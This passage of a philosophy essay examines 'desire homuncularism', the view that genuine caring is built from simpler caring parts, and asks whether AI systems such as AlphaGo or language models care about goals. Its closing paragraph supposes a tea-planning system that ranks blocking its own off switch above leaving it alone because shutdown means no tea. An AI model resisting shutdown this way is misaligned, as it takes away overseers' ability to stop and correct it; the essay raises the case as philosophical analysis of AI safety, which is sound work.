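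Someone might grant that the planner ranks tea above biscuits and still deny that it *cares* about tea. *Desire homuncularism* develops Dennett's late suggestion that a genuine mind consists of parts that themselves have simpler forms of caring. It contrasts a company, which still aims at profit after replacing an employee, with a volunteer club, whose aims come from what its members want and so shift when someone joins or leaves. The club is also harder to fool, because someone would have to deceive its members one by one, whereas altering a spreadsheet could satisfy the company's single aim.

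On this view, complex desires are built out of simpler ones. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, doesn't care about winning, and present language models may not care about anything either. The philosopher Keith Frankish calls these models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt". The view doesn't require the parts to be biological, so a machine with the right structure could care.

The view explains why a single number labelled "value" seems too thin to be a desire. It is less clear that caring requires parts that care. People can care intensely about one thing, and drugs can satisfy a craving without supplying anything good, so being hard to fool seems to be a matter of degree. The simplest parts that care cannot have caring parts of their own, so the view also needs a starting point. Its starting point comes from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who finds the beginnings of purpose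 in pairs of physical processes that keep each other going. It is open to dispute whether that is already caring or only something that caring might grow out of.

*Desire homuncularism* also suggests that a system indifferent to its goals would be more like a tool and easier to shut down safely, whereas one that cared about them would be more likely to fight for them. The planner gives some reason to doubt the claim about indifferent systems. Suppose its model includes an off switch, one of its moves is to block the switch, and it predicts no tea if somebody turns the planner off. It would then rank blocking the switch above leaving the switch alone, simply because blocking leads to more tea.
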